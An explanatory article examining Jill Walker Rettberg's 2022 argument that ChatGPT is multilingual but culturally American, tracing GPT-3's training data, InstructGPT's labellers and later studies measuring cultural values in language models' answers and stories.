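# Jill Walker Rettberg's argument that ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural

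## What Rettberg argued in December 2022

On 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the digital culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg published an essay on her blog titled *ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural, and it’s learning your values*. She argued that ChatGPT can converse in many languages but draws only on the culture of the United States, whichever language it answers in. She also argued that its users are teaching it their own values, so the American slant would not last. When she wrote the essay, ChatGPT was free and outsiders knew little about how OpenAI had trained it. Some later accounts wrongly date the essay to early 2023.

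Rettberg is professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen and has kept a research blog since 2000. She comes from an Australian family and has lived mostly in Norway since the age of eight, according to her funding proposal *AI STORIES* (2023). The Norwegian language prompted her argument, and Norway is the essay's running example.

Rettberg's argument depends on how developers train systems like ChatGPT. These systems use a language model, a program that generates text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages and books. Developers then train it further on human feedback. They pay people, known as labellers, to write good answers to sample prompts and to rank the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model learns from those rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers adjust the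 language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Rettberg thought culture had entered ChatGPT through both the documents and the labellers' preferences.

### From fluent Norwegian to American values

Rettberg could not find out what texts ChatGPT had learned from, so she relied on papers about GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the earlier models on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Most of the essay goes through those papers. She gives her own impressions of ChatGPT's answers but does not test it further, and she uses the word "presumably" at several connecting steps in her argument.

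Her account of how a culture gets from texts into a model goes by way of word vectors. During training, a model assigns each word (strictly each token, which is often a word but can be a piece of one) a long list of numbers. The list works like a set of coordinates, and words that often occur together in the training texts end up close together in the resulting space. Rettberg illustrates this with the opening of a free, self-published novel, whose narrator stares down a yelling girl and then talks about girls "stupid" enough to tangle with his family. Feed a model enough of that and "girl" will sit near "yelling" and "stupid". (She treats the axes of this space and the model's billions of parameters as the same thing. They are not: a vector has thousands of entries, and the parameters are all the adjustable numbers in the network. Her argument survives the slip.)

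Rettberg answers "Maybe" to the hope that, with enough text, better passages outweigh the bad ones. She puts more weight on the labellers, who would presumably have marked down any answer that assumed girls are stupid. But their feedback made the model less offensive by bringing it closer to the values of a particular group of people. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of about forty contractors, whom Rettberg took to be in the United States, and acknowledged a bias towards the cultural values of English-speaking people.

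ChatGPT's fluent Norwegian bothered Rettberg because a Norwegian user could reasonably assume that the system had some grounding in Norway. On her reading, it had learned mainly from English texts and then from American preferences, and its fluency hid both. She drew three conclusions from this, and "monocultural" has a different sense in each.

Rettberg wrote that ChatGPT has little information about Norwegian culture, and that what it has presumably comes from English-language sources, which it translates into Norwegian as it responds.

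Her next point is that OpenAI had explicitly aligned ChatGPT with US values and laws, which in many cases are close to Norwegian and European ones, but presumably not in all. This overlap makes Norway a fairly weak test case, since an American slant is harder to notice where the two countries agree. Checking the claim properly requires comparing the model's answers with people's. Many researchers do this by giving a model questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey, and seeing which country's respondents answer most similarly. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2023, according to an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

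Rettberg also noticed that ChatGPT's answers kept falling back on US genres, such as standard self-help strategies and the formulaic school essay, which she calls the "three paragraph essay" in the text and the five paragraph essay in a comment below it. A reader named Alistair related this to teaching. People were asking whether ChatGPT could write good student essays, and it seemed that it could, if one's idea of a good essay came from a particular model of education.

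Rettberg used one word for all three, and in December 2022 there was little reason to separate them. But one can change without the others. The Conversation gives an example from the following year, when ChatGPT was given a story about a couple in Madrid who tipped four per cent and suggested that they were frugal or unhappy with the service. By early 2024, it correctly pointed to cultural differences when asked to judge a tip. Yet when given a story about dinner guests who arrived at 8:30 p.m., it still offered reasons why they were late, although the story didn't say what time they were invited for. It still assumed an American dinner hour, even though it could describe a foreign custom when a question required it. Better knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the defaults have changed. A model might also give the survey answers of a typical Norwegian while laying out every reply like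 an American school essay.

### Teaching the model by rating it

Rettberg expected ChatGPT to change. "But this won't last," she wrote, because users could rate every answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. While InstructGPT had learned from forty contractors, ChatGPT was now collecting ratings from many thousands of people around the world, who were labelling data for OpenAI without pay.

She also thought the company could sort those judgements by group. Users had to open an account, so OpenAI knew her email address and the country she was connecting from, and could treat her ratings as a sample of "Norwegian values". It also knew her device, browser and operating system, which can indicate class and income. Presumably OpenAI would learn what different groups prefer and tune its models to each, perhaps for groups as narrow as Mac users in Norway who sometimes connect from a fairly recent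 iPhone. She compared this to customised advertising, with an artificial companion in place of the advertisement. Perhaps Norway would not need to build a Norwegian AI, because OpenAI would supply one.

In the comments, Deena Larsen objected that ChatGPT's users are a self-selected group with time, internet access and literacy. Rettberg replied that a million people had already signed up, so the group must be somewhat diverse, and that OpenAI could weight the answers of different groups as survey researchers do. Weighting can only correct the proportions of groups that use ChatGPT, so it would still leave out people who never log in. Rettberg then added that all this concerned only the alignment of values, and that more countries and regions ought to train their own AI on their own data, perhaps under their own rules, as the Māori require for data in their language. She evidently thought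 that ratings could shift a model's values, but that closing the gap in its knowledge required different texts.

Rettberg's essay describes users influencing the model. The "your values" in its title are the values ChatGPT learns from its users, and she does not argue that ChatGPT changes those users' values. She warned in later work that generative AI may streamline human expression into American patterns, as the University of Bergen reports in *How generative AI endangers cultural narratives*.

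### Bulgarian, and the "multilingual" half

Melania Berbatova, a doctoral student in machine learning and language technologies at Sofia University, questioned Rettberg's assumption that ChatGPT was multilingual. She commented under the essay that she had run similar experiments in Bulgarian with much worse results. ChatGPT made up words, gave false facts and examples, and often mistook Bulgarian for Russian. Norwegian has around five million speakers and Bulgarian, by her count, nine or ten million, so the number of speakers could not explain the difference, and she asked Rettberg what could.

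Berbatova's later work suggests part of an answer. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Large Language Models for Bulgarian Language*, Berbatova and Salambashev (2023) again found ChatGPT sometimes replying in Russian to Bulgarian prompts and producing non-existent words that looked like truncated real ones. They connect this with other researchers' findings that ChatGPT had trouble generating text in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, and that language models by default split words into tokens with a tool built for English, which splits words in other languages badly. Bulgarian, unlike Norwegian, does not use the Latin alphabet.

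They also tried to measure how much the models made up. They had two OpenAI models answer 566 questions from Bulgarian school-leaving exams in six subjects, five times each, and treated disagreement among the five answers as a sign of invention. The model behind ChatGPT did worse than an older one on every measure. The method is rough, since a broad question such as "Philosophy is..." can get different answers that may all be true, and philosophy did score worst on most measures. They also didn't run the same test in other languages, so the scores cannot show that the models do worse in Bulgarian than in Norwegian.

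They observed that many of the errors made sense once a translation program had turned the text into English. For example, ChatGPT used *rezonirane*, which sounds like the English "reasoning" but does not have that meaning in Bulgarian. Such mistakes count against calling ChatGPT multilingual, at least in 2023, but they also seem to show English influencing its Bulgarian, roughly as Rettberg had supposed.

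In *Does ChatGPT Adapt Itself to the Language Used*, Nikolova Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix (2025) examine how far that fault was temporary. They describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's answers in other languages were very close in content to its English ones, even for tasks like cover letters, where conventions differ. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the system works partly by translating from English. Nikolova Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix then compared GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT, with GPT-4.5 in English and six other languages, including Bulgarian. The prompts included an email to a dentist, a short poem about autumn and the question why French people eat snails. They counted an answer as independent of English if it differed significantly from the English version in ways that better suited speakers of the language.

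GPT-3.5 passed on 11 of 42 answers (26.19 per cent) and GPT-4.5 on 34 (80.95 per cent). Each of the six languages had six shared prompts and one of its own. The improvement is large, but the test was small, and the authors marked the answers themselves, consulting native speakers when in doubt. The GPT-3.5 result fits what Rettberg described in 2022. The GPT-4.5 result suggests that her description soon became outdated for knowledge and forms, although jokes and poems remained weak spots and none of the prompts measured values. The authors also report that GPT-4.5 no longer wrote worse in languages with little text online.

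### Classrooms, copies and a colleague's addition

Teachers took an interest in the essay almost immediately. Amit Ray, one of the first commenters, promised to share it with students "past, present, and future", and a Norwegian teacher's podcast featured Rettberg in an episode on ChatGPT. Norwegian student blogs cited her point that an answer in Norwegian doesn't necessarily reflect an understanding of Norway.

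In early 2023 the MIT Teaching + Learning Lab recommended Rettberg's essay to MIT's instructors in *Teaching & Learning with ChatGPT*. Under the heading of student privacy, the lab quoted her passage on what OpenAI knows about its users. It suggested that an instructor or assistant might enter the prompts and share the results, so that students need not use ChatGPT themselves. Rettberg had used the same facts to explain how ChatGPT would come to fit its users. If a class follows the lab's advice, its students give OpenAI neither data nor ratings for that purpose.

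Pages in Spanish, French, Portuguese and Greek also linked to the essay. The number of links overstates the essay's readership, because several of the pages are copies or translations of a single article. One piece about AI companies running out of training data appears in English, French and Portuguese, and again in a garbled rewording in which Rettberg is a professor of "Digital Tradition". Some writers who used her argument changed it. A Maltese business site attributed ChatGPT's monoculture to the values of the programmers who first trained it, whereas Rettberg had pointed to web texts and paid contractors. The investment firm Outlier Ventures stayed closer to her argument. Its article on using ChatGPT to moderate online communities cited the essay as a warning that ChatGPT's abilities across borders are misleading.

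Scott Rettberg (2023) made the most substantial addition to the argument in *Cyborg Authorship*, in a section headed "Monoculturalism". He is her colleague at Bergen and co-directs a research centre with her, so his agreement is not independent support, but he discussed the exams OpenAI uses to measure its progress, which she had not. The company reported GPT-4's results on American admissions tests, Advanced Placement exams and bar exams, and also reported that in 24 of 26 other languages the model beat the previous best English-language results. Scott Rettberg thought the model could work in many languages and still be culturally narrow, because the tests themselves rely heavily on American knowledge. He wrote that ChatGPT "is learning to speak American". Exams used only for measurement do not train a model, so their influence would have to come through the people who read the scores and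 decide what to improve next.

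## How training could make one culture dominant

OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT support Rettberg's claims about the training texts fairly well. They contradict part of what she wrote about the labellers, but her conclusion may still hold.

### GPT-3's training texts

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the five datasets that GPT-3 learned from. The largest is Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. OpenAI kept the pages that resembled collections it already considered good and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. WebText2 consists of pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit. A link qualified if it had at least three "karma", points that Reddit users give by voting (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). The other three datasets are the English Wikipedia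 and two collections of books, which OpenAI called only Books1 and Books2.

OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to see more of the datasets it thought were better, so it did not use them in proportion to their size. Dividing a dataset's share of the training mix by its share of all 499 billion tokens shows how heavily it was weighted relative to its size. A result of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal.

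| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Share of training mix | Mix ÷ tokens | Rettberg's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 82.2% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 4 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3 |

Rettberg seems to have rounded the token shares to whole percentages before dividing, which hardly changes the weighting for WebText2 but lowers Wikipedia's from 5 to 3. These figures support her conclusion that WebText2 was the most heavily weighted dataset. But Brown and colleagues also report how many times GPT-3 went through each dataset, and that count puts Wikipedia first, with 3.4 passes to WebText2's 2.9. The passes don't quite match the reported shares, since a 22 per cent share would imply about 3.5 passes over WebText2. Either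 way, more than a fifth of the mix depended on what a few Reddit users had upvoted. Rettberg pointed out that these users aren't a representative sample of humanity, which makes an American lean likely but doesn't show how large it is.

Her example of the yelling girl has weaker evidence. BookCorpus contains novels like the one she quoted, and many people assumed it was one of OpenAI's two book collections, Books1 and Books2. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) puts BookCorpus at just over 11,000 books and describes Books1 and Books2 as much larger and unreleased. BookCorpus could therefore have been only a part of them, if it was included at all.

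Rettberg also wrote that ChatGPT "is trained on English-language texts". By word count, 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data was in English. But GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so roughly 20 billion of them may have been in other languages. Even the ten megabytes of French that an English-only filter missed gave its predecessor, GPT-2, some ability to translate French. GPT-3 must have learned Norwegian from Norwegian text, and some of that text was presumably about Norway. There can't have been much Norwegian, since Italian, the fifth most common language, made up only 0.6 per cent of the data. Rettberg's guess that the model got most of its knowledge of Norway from English sources is therefore plausible, but the data don't confirm it.

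The Italian figure comes from *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), which also compares GPT-3's data with the web. In 2021 English made up 44.9 per cent of Common Crawl, less than half its share of GPT-3's training data. The years and counting methods differ, but the gap is so wide that OpenAI's choices probably made the data much more English than the web it came from.

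### From English to American

English text can come from many countries, so Rettberg relied on *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) for evidence that much of it is American. The paper examined C4, a public corpus of 156 billion tokens. C4's makers took one month of Common Crawl, kept the English pages and filtered them further. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of the pages were stored and found 51.3 per cent on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many.

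The 51.3 per cent could easily overstate how much of the corpus Americans wrote, because server location is only a rough guide to who wrote a page. A Nigerian newspaper, for example, may well rent space in an American data centre. The corpus also contains text that Google translated into English by machine. Its largest single source was Google's patent site, where more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English.

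C4's makers also removed every page containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive terms. Using a program that estimates dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. Less than a third of the removed pages were mainly sexual. Rettberg cited this as evidence of bias. It also makes "American" an imprecise label for the dominant culture. The people whose writing was removed were largely American too, so a model trained on C4 would reflect one part of American culture much more than the rest.

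But C4 can only stand in for the Common Crawl data that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI filtered that data from 41 monthly snapshots and never released it. The finding about servers probably carries over, since both datasets come from the same archive. The finding about dialects may not, because Dodge and colleagues mention no blocklist for GPT-3, only filters for similarity to other collections and for duplicates.

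OpenAI published no such table of datasets for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, but *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates their training data from their tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so the merges reflect what was in the sample. The estimate for GPT-3.5 is 3.2 per cent non-English text. That is lower than GPT-3's share, but 62.6 per cent of the estimated mix was computer code, and non-English text made up about 8.5 per cent of the rest. For GPT-4o the estimate is 39 per cent non-English, with French the largest language at 2.9 per cent. The sample used to build a tokenizer may not match the data the model later trained on. The estimates also stop at 2024, so they are of little use for judging the models people use now.

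### The labellers and their instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, GPT-3 was trained on written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model was trained on every pair of these ranked answers to minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss gets smaller as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Finally, InstructGPT was adjusted to get higher scores from the reward model, using 31,000 prompts.

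OpenAI limited how much that last step could change the model. It penalised InstructGPT for moving away from the model that the first step had produced, and it mixed in more training on GPT-3's original texts to preserve the model's other abilities. Human feedback built on whatever culture GPT-3 had already absorbed.

Rettberg called the labellers "US-based contractors". Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the roughly forty labellers, 19 answered a voluntary survey, of whom 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. More than half the group didn't answer, and the survey recorded nationality rather than residence, so some of the Filipinos may have been living in the United States. Still, the paper doesn't support calling the whole group "US-based". The description fits an earlier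 OpenAI project better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its labellers, 21 of whom answered a survey, were more likely to be White and American.

Rettberg's statement that ChatGPT is "explicitly aligned with US values and laws" is also hard to trace to InstructGPT. It resembles the stated aim of a separate OpenAI experiment from 2021, which she also cites. Johnson and colleagues report that researchers in that experiment adjusted GPT-3 with a small set of texts chosen for their values, aiming for behaviour in line with American and international human rights law. Ouyang and colleagues mention the experiment as related work, not as part of the method they used for InstructGPT.

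Rettberg's argument probably holds even if most of the labellers weren't American, because they weren't free to apply their own standards. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so a labeller in Manila who followed the instructions well was helping to pass on the standards of a company in San Francisco. The researchers had also picked labellers partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, with a rough cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. Ouyang and colleagues say outright that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

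InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit came partly from instructions telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, instructions that reflected American manners could also shape the model's answers.

However, for the final evaluations, OpenAI asked labellers to favour answers that were "sensitive to internationality" and didn't assume that "football" meant the American game or "the president" meant the American president. Labellers may not have applied this rule throughout training, because the training instructions changed during the project and put helpfulness first. But someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem before Rettberg wrote about it.

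The feedback could also have taught the model only a limited amount about values. Only 1.1 per cent of the reward model's training prompts included a request for a moral judgement, and 7.7 per cent included a request for opinions. By OpenAI's count, at least 96 per cent of the prompts were in English. Norwegian is on the paper's list of other languages, but labellers were supposed to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. Yet InstructGPT followed instructions in French and other languages better than GPT-3 did. Any norms it learned from feedback in English could therefore carry over to languages in which it had received hardly any feedback, much as Rettberg feared for Norwegian.

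### When the values were set

If American values were already present before any feedback, they must have come from pretraining. Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence that they did. They gave GPT-3 texts with clear values, many of them at odds with majority opinion in the United States, and had it summarise each one three to five times. For nearly every text, at least one summary changed the values expressed, often towards American majority opinion. A summary of Australia's firearms rules warned of lost liberties. Another turned a speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration.

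The study is exploratory, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves. They compared the summaries with answers to the World Values Survey, but the comparisons are sometimes loose. For example, 69.5 per cent of Americans chose freedom over security, but so did 51.2 per cent of Australians. Other summaries were wrong. GPT-3 described a passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape, and it lost the meaning of a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. One of the two prompts asked for an explanation suited to a "second grader", an American school term that could itself have influenced the model.

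The authors name the model only as DaVinci, the full-size GPT-3. This suggests they used the version trained without human feedback, although OpenAI also offered an early InstructGPT through the same service from early 2021, and some of the texts date from that year. If it was plain GPT-3, labellers cannot have caused the drift. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this "American accent" as more a matter of moral framing than style, but it draws on the same experiment and so adds no independent support.

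*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked when models' values changed during the later stages of training. Most of the change came when the models learned to imitate written answers, the equivalent of InstructGPT's first step. Training on preferences between answers then changed little with the usual datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that differed sharply in values, preference training could override the values set in the first step. If the same applies to InstructGPT, the answers that labellers wrote would have mattered more than their rankings. Ratings from ChatGPT's users are also preferences, so they may not change a model's values much unless the answers being rated differ in values.

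None of this evidence shows how much of the cultural slant comes from pretraining and how much from later training. *Value Drifts* examines only the later training, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does not score models until that training has begun. Johnson and colleagues' small set of summaries is still the most direct evidence here that GPT-3's training texts were enough to produce an American slant.

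### Norwegian by way of English

Rettberg also supposed that ChatGPT translates what it knows about Norway into Norwegian "on the fly". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) looked for signs of this kind of translation inside four openly released models as they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers. The researchers converted the numbers at intermediate layers into words as if each layer were the last. While one model was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared at the end. Small grammatical words like *du* and *le* did not appear in English first.

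The effect varied with the training data. In Mandarin, 41 per cent of words passed through English in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 per cent in Gemma, which has English as its only listed training language. Model size may also have contributed to the difference. In a second test, the researchers steered the models towards a topic by adding numbers to their intermediate layers. Numbers taken from English sentences worked better than numbers taken from sentences in the language the model was writing in.

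Other researchers think that models store concepts in a form that belongs to no language but is closest to English. Schut and colleagues suggest that the two sides may be measuring different things. The other studies mostly had models produce a single token, such as the translation of one word, while Schut and colleagues had models write freely, and a model may hold a shared concept without using it when it writes. They also cite work showing that models trained heavily on Japanese are centred on Japanese, so English has no special place in these systems beyond its share of the data.

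Rettberg's phrase "on the fly" was a good guess about how such models choose many of their words, though this study included neither Norwegian nor an OpenAI model. It describes the whole process poorly, since the models don't finish an English sentence and then translate it. It also doesn't explain where the knowledge came from. Schut and colleagues found that models handle facts about capital cities in much the same layers whatever the language. A fact learned from a Norwegian newspaper could pass through something close to English before the model states it in Norwegian.

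The inference from English to American values is even weaker. People in Lagos, Delhi and Sydney use the same English word for "family" but disagree about what children owe their parents. A model that initially represents the Norwegian word *familie* close to the English word therefore does not necessarily adopt an American view of those obligations. Schut and colleagues write that English-centred processing may lead to Western bias, but they cite other studies for the bias and did not test the link themselves. A model could also learn American values from Norwegian text, such as translated American self-help books, without processing it through English. Changing the training language does not guarantee a change in values either, as one model trained on Arabic did not move towards Arab values.

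## What tests of answers and stories show

Researchers can also test Rettberg's claim without knowing how developers trained a model, by comparing its answers with survey data. Some ask the model the survey's questions directly. Others ask it to invent survey respondents or advise someone with a dilemma, because few people use a chatbot to fill in questionnaires, and a model may answer a questionnaire differently from how it talks to users.

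Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five of OpenAI's models ten survey questions and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries' values. The answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but moved closer to another culture's values when the prompt named that culture.

### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Tao and colleagues worked in English, but Rettberg was worried about Norwegian. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the user lived. Another model labelled each reply as for, against or neither, and the topic's score was the share in favour among the replies that took a side. For example, seven replies for, one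 against and two neither would give a score of 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers scored people's real answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in the same way. They measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the model's scores and a country's, which is high when the topics fall in a similar order of support in both.

Rystrøm and colleagues counted a model as having US-centric bias if it matched American values better than those of the countries where the language is native. All six models showed this bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Danish is the closest of these languages to Rettberg's Norwegian example. In Danish, GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT, leaned towards American values, and OpenAI's later models did so less. The Portuguese result counts against Rettberg's claim that the language makes no difference,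 and Rystrøm and colleagues don't explain it. The number of speakers can't be the whole reason, since Dutch has about four times as many speakers as Danish but more models showed the bias in Dutch.

The bias may also be slight. The countries' survey scores mostly correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, so fairly few topics distinguish American answers from Dutch ones. The models' best alignment scores were only about 0.4, so a model with US-centric bias may match Americans badly and the Dutch a little worse.

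Rystrøm and colleagues mainly tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. This held for Google's three Gemma models in all four languages. For OpenAI's three models it clearly held only in English, and in Dutch the ones with better language scores matched local values worse. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted its alignment with local values more strongly than its language skill did. In the published version, they added a third family of models and checked the labelling by hand on 200 statements, with 91 per cent agreement. They again found no consistent link between language skill and alignment outside Gemma, though two captions list different languages as exceptions, so the results for single languages are less reliable than the overall one. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers match local values,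 which was Rettberg's worry about ChatGPT's Norwegian.

### Advice and manners

Newer models show a slant too, but it is harder to call American. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts represented users from ten countries. (The abstract mentions seven languages, but the paper lists nine.) Two other models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the World Values Survey score for the user's country from each reply's score.

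On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey scores. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models based their advice to Japanese users on an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

| Country | Survey score | Score of the advice | Gap |
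|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The size of the gaps is doubtful. On single questions, several countries have survey scores of exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Jeripity Venkata writes that their averages lie at the ends of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, 1 marks the lowest-scoring country and 5 the highest, in which case a 3 for a country and a 3 for a piece of advice don't mean the same thing. The two scoring models were also given each user's country, so stereotypes in the models could have affected the results.

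The order of the countries is more trustworthy. Nigerians gave far more collectivist answers than the Japanese in the survey, yet the models gave Nigerian users slightly more individualist advice than they gave Japanese users. If one takes the gaps at face value, American users also got advice more individualist than American opinion. The slant was strongest on marriage and women's careers, but when a user wanted to challenge a manager, the models advised more deference than the surveys predicted.

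The effect of prompt language varied by model. When the prompt named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. The switch made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's advice.

Models are also less accurate about differences between countries than their fluency suggests. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimate each society's average ratings. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were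 stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in kissing and flirting.

Asking in local languages improved the models' estimates a little. But none of the four models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. The survey's respondents were mostly students and didn't represent their countries, although asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates.

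Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these default ratings with people's survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The defaults seem to reflect how the models represent America, which differs from the norms that American respondents reported. Rettberg's word "American" describes the defaults only in that sense.

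### When the language changes the answer

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that the cultural tendencies of OpenAI's GPT varied with the language it was used in, so it was not monocultural in the literal sense of drawing on the same culture in every language. They gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (focused on a person's ties to others) and more holistic (focused on context). ERNIE, a popular Chinese model, showed the same pattern. In a practical task, GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements with an interdependent message when the researchers used Chinese.

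Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found something similar in ordinary advice. They wrote 20 questions on subjects like health, business and education, with no cultural cues, and asked them of five small and mid-sized open models in six languages. They then translated all the replies into English and used another model to classify which of six cultures each one reflected. The label usually matched the culture associated with the original language. The replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse than those in English.

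These findings rule out the literal reading, at least for these models, but they don't show whether the answers suit the people who speak the language. GPT's answers can become more interdependent in Chinese and still differ noticeably from what people in China think. Jain and Chopra's judge might have recognised an Indian answer from a mention of rupees, even if the advice was the same as in English. Their "English/Western" category also doesn't separate American culture from British or Australian culture. The results are compatible with those of Rystrøm and colleagues, who found that changing the language changed the answers but often left them closer to American values than to local ones.

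### How steady the measurements are

A model's place on a map of values can also depend on how researchers phrase the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries lie, though this is a less specific result than landing next to the United States. Two small Chinese models were so far towards the secular end of the other axis that they didn't fit on the paper's plot.

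Nguyen and Ahmad then compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models, using a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread among different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries on it. In 25 of 29 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

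So much noise makes it risky to say that one model is more American than another. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models share a culture, because if all twelve had the same values, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be high even for a model that answered quite steadily.

AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic texts, should have moved towards Arab countries if those texts determined its values. It refused to answer the question about national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They concluded that the Western clustering may reflect the questionnaire more than the training data. But one model with a substituted answer is weak evidence against the training data as the explanation. They also asked every question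 in English, even of the Chinese and Arabic models, so their test cannot separate the effect of a model's training from that of an English questionnaire.

### One plot for 236 countries

None of these tests covers literary or rhetorical forms, such as the American genres that Rettberg had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. To examine these forms, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. The prompt for Norway was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", and the prompts for other countries differed only in the nationality.

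In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, which is losing its people or its history. She organises a community event, the town revives and she stays. In the Norwegian stories, a girl in a village by a fjord meets a forest spirit who warns that people and nature are out of balance, and the girl usually rallies the village. In one Ghanaian story, young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist puts on a festival and teaches them the traditional dances. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the American titles began with "The Last Train".

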